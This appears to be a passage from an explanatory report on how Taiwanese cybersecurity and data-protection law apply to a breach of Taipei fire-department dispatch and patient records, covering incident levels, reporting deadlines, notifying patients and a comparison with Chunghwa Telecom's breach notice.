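The Cyber Security Management Act governs how public bodies report incidents. Official slides on its latest revision, *資通安全管理法修正重點* (2025), give 24 September 2025 as the date of promulgation. The revised act was almost certainly in force by 5 January 2026, when the ministry's detailed rules, *資通安全事件通報應變及演練辦法* (2026), took effect, because those rules cite the revised act's article numbers.

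A public body must report an incident on the ministry's platform within one hour of learning of it and propose one of four levels for it. The levels cover leaks, altered data and outages, but on the published evidence only leaks are relevant to the Taipei case.

| Level | Leaks that qualify | Time to check the level | Time to control the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor leak of non-core information | 8 hours | 72 hours |
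| 2 | Serious leak of non-core information, or minor leak of core information unrelated to critical infrastructure | 8 hours | 72 hours |
| 3 | Serious leak of core information unrelated to critical infrastructure, or minor leak of official secrets or of core information about running critical infrastructure | 2 hours | 36 hours |
| 4 | Serious leak of official secrets or of core information about running critical infrastructure, or any leak of state secrets | 2 hours | 36 hours |

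Levels 3 and 4 count as major incidents, and the body's security chief must call a meeting to deal with them. At every level, the body must submit an investigation report within a month unless it gets an extension.

The copying of Taipei's dispatch records was probably at least level 3, because dispatch is a fire department's core work and the Control Yuan (監察院) treats it as regional critical infrastructure. In its accusation in the Taoyuan case, the Investigation Bureau described the theft of dispatch data as a violation of official secrets, which also points to at least level 3. Whether the breach was level 3 or 4 depends on whether the leak was minor or serious, and the rules set no number of records for either. Taipei could reasonably call a leak of a dozen old entries minor, but it would struggle to say the same of a year of cases or a live feed.

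The patient platform could be put at a lower level, although its contents are more sensitive. Until January 2026, even a minor leak of "sensitive information", which included personal data, was a level 3 incident. The ministry dropped that category, explaining in *資通安全事件通報及應變辦法修正條文對照表* that such information is already part of a body's business information. That is true, but dropping the category changes the result for an old system. If Taipei classes the platform as non-core, open access to heart readings and ambulance video is now a level 1 or 2 incident, and the department has twice as long to act. New Taipei treats its own patient-record system as core, which is a good reason to treat Taipei's the same way.

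A lack of proof that data leaked from the platform would probably not excuse Taipei from reporting, because the act defines an incident broadly enough to include a failed safeguard.

The deadlines for reporting an incident and controlling the damage run from when the body learns of it, while the time limit for checking the incident's level starts when the supervising body receives the report. If the fire department first heard of the breach from Acronis's report on 4 November, it had to report within an hour and, for a major incident, control the damage by noon on 6 November at the latest. The one-month limit for the investigation report probably runs from then, making it due about 6 December. If the department learned of the breach only from the wider coverage on 9 November, the report is due about 11 December. The act's enforcement rules require this report to cover the scope and root cause,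 so it should state how many records the agents copied and whether the API required a login.

The report goes to the city government, which supervises the fire department, and the city informs the ministry of the incident's level. Neither step involves the National Fire Agency, so its silence may mean only that Taipei reported to somebody else. A private supplier may have no duty to report to the ministry, but under the enforcement rules a contractor that learns of an incident in its work for a public body must tell that body immediately.

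None of this obliges the fire department to publish anything. The ministry's response procedure, *各機關資通安全事件通報及應變處理作業程序*, predates the 2026 rules and lets each body decide whether to announce an incident after considering the effect on the people involved. It also provides for a press officer in the response team. The revised act has a provision on assistance and announcements in major incidents, so the level Taipei chose for this incident may affect what the public learns.

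### Whether Taipei has to tell patients and callers

Under Article 33 of the revised cybersecurity act, any incident that leaks personal data is also subject to the Personal Data Protection Act. Article 12 of that act contains the duty to notify, so a department that has reported a leak to the ministry may still have to notify patients.

The older version of Article 12 applies when a body breaks the act and personal data is stolen or leaked as a result. The body must establish the facts and then notify the people affected in a suitable way, but the article sets no deadline. Legislators revised the article in late 2025, removing the requirement that the body must have broken the act and adding a duty to report some incidents to the authorities. They let the cabinet decide when the revision would take effect, and it is unclear whether it was in force in November 2026.

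The copying of the dispatch records is well established, but under the older version of the act, the department broke the law only if it had failed to protect them properly, which depends partly on whether the API required a login. Leaving patients' data open without a login on the patient platform is hard to defend, but large-scale copying of that data is unproven. The newer version would make the duty to notify people in the dispatch records much clearer, because the copying alone would trigger it.

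The department can look up the full entries for people whose names are not in the copied records, so the missing names would be a weak reason not to notify them. The harder problem is that a full entry identifies the caller, who is often not the patient.

Notifying patients of the breach by text message could itself violate their privacy, because the phone number in a dispatch record may not be theirs. If a woman has a seizure at work and a colleague calls 119, the dispatch system has the colleague's number. A text to that number would reach him instead of her, and any detail about the emergency would tell him more than he needs to know. In other cases the number may belong to a shop, a former partner or someone who has since taken it over.

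The department can identify more patients by matching the dispatch entry with the ambulance crew's record, which will usually name a patient who went to hospital. According to 臺北市政府主計處's *市政統計週報(第1350號)* (2025), crews took about 72,000 people to hospital in the first eight months of 2025. On roughly a fifth of ambulance runs, crews took nobody to hospital, and for many of these the department may have only the caller's details.

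The amount of work depends on how much the agents copied. One afternoon of records from seven districts would cover about 50 runs, which a clerk could check in a day or two. A full year would cover about 63,000 hospital patients if the seven districts have an average share of the city's cases. That would be a large job but still possible, because many patients could receive a standard letter.

The City of Columbus' *Columbus Identifies Protected Health Information from Cyberattack* (2025) describes a US fire department database with similar dispatch records, some of which included short notes on medical care. The city found health information on fewer than 1,000 people in the database and announced this about seven months after the attack. The records sometimes included names and birth dates, which made people easier to identify than the fields copied in Taipei did.

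The enforcement rules of Taiwan's data-protection act allow an organization to give public notice, for example on a website or in the news, when notifying people individually would cost too much. The organization must then consider what is technically possible and the privacy of the people affected. Each notice must state what happened to the data and what the organization has done about it.

Taipei would therefore probably have to notify patients it can identify through crew records, and could use a public notice for the rest. The notice should give the dates, districts and types of call, so that the woman with the seizure could recognise her own case without the city telling her colleague anything. Where a record suggests violence at home, the department should first contact the patient privately, because they may need to act on the news. The duty does not cover patients who have died,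 but the city may still have to notify relatives whose own data is in the record.

The fire department's data-protection rules let anyone who proves their identity ask for the personal data it holds on them, without waiting for a letter. That data includes access logs and incident records, so a former ambulance patient could ask whether anyone had opened their record on the platform. The department can refuse in some circumstances, which might include a criminal investigation.

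### What Chunghwa Telecom told its customers

Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, published a notice on 30 November 2026 about a different attack that used automated AI tools. According to BigGo Finance's summary of the notice, *Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom Hit by Automated AI Hacker Attack* (2026), the attackers may have accessed about 46,000 records of people who had entered the company's past prize draws.

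| Item | Chunghwa Telecom's notice | Public information on Taipei's dispatch records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | About 46,000 | Unknown |
| Data involved | Names, identity-card numbers, telephone numbers | Times, response types, case status, street-level locations, according to Acronis |
| Data not involved | Passwords, card numbers, payment details | No official statement found |
| Investigator | Outside security firm | No official statement found |
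| Misuse | No evidence so far | No official statement found |
| Contact | Text messages to customers and a free 24-hour line | No dedicated contact announced |
| Protection offered | A warning flag on affected identity numbers and stricter identity checks | None announced |

The most useful items are the list of data, which tells customers what to watch for, and the protection offered, which makes it harder for someone else to open a telephone account in their names. The company's statement on misuse is less useful because the company can check only its own systems, not what the attackers did with a copy of the data.

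Chunghwa Telecom could notify the people affected more easily than Taipei could, because its records included their telephone numbers and a notice about an old prize draw would not embarrass anyone. As a listed company, it also had to inform investors. But its 46,000 records are close to the number of patients in a year of dispatch records from seven districts, so the possible size of the Taipei breach does not justify notifying no one.

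### Accounting to the public

The Ministry of Digital Affairs was more open about the July attack on government agencies. According to Focus Taiwan, the Financial Times reported on 12 August that the attackers had taken over at least 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. The ministry responded the next day. It said that it had issued its first alerts on 20 July and that the affected agencies had completed their response, but it did not say where the attack came from.

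The ministry had known about the July attack for more than three weeks and gave a detailed account only after the press did. The press reported the BOSSAI breach in early November, but a month later no similar account had followed. This may be because the July attack came from abroad and hit several government agencies, while the Taipei system belongs to a city and prosecutors were about to make arrests. The need to keep the investigation secret was a good reason for silence until the searches ended on 13 November. It is a weaker reason now, because the city could give the number of records and the dates they cover without naming a suspect.

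On 25 June 2026, before BOSSAI became known, the ministry's Administration for Cyber Security also warned government agencies to check their network equipment, 三立新聞網 reported, because it had found management pages that anyone on the internet could reach. The administration page of the supplier's database had much the same problem, but there is no sign that the warning reached the agencies' suppliers.

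In Taoyuan, Lai Chia-mei (賴嘉美), deputy head of the civil affairs bureau, told 詹 that the bureau would penalise unlicensed funeral operators under the law on funeral services, and repeated the advice to look up a business on the city's website. This would have helped the families who allegedly dealt with Su, because he had no registration. It offers less protection against an established business that buys stolen data. The three funeral businesses in the New Taipei bribery case were incorporated companies, so a family that looked one up might well have found nothing wrong.
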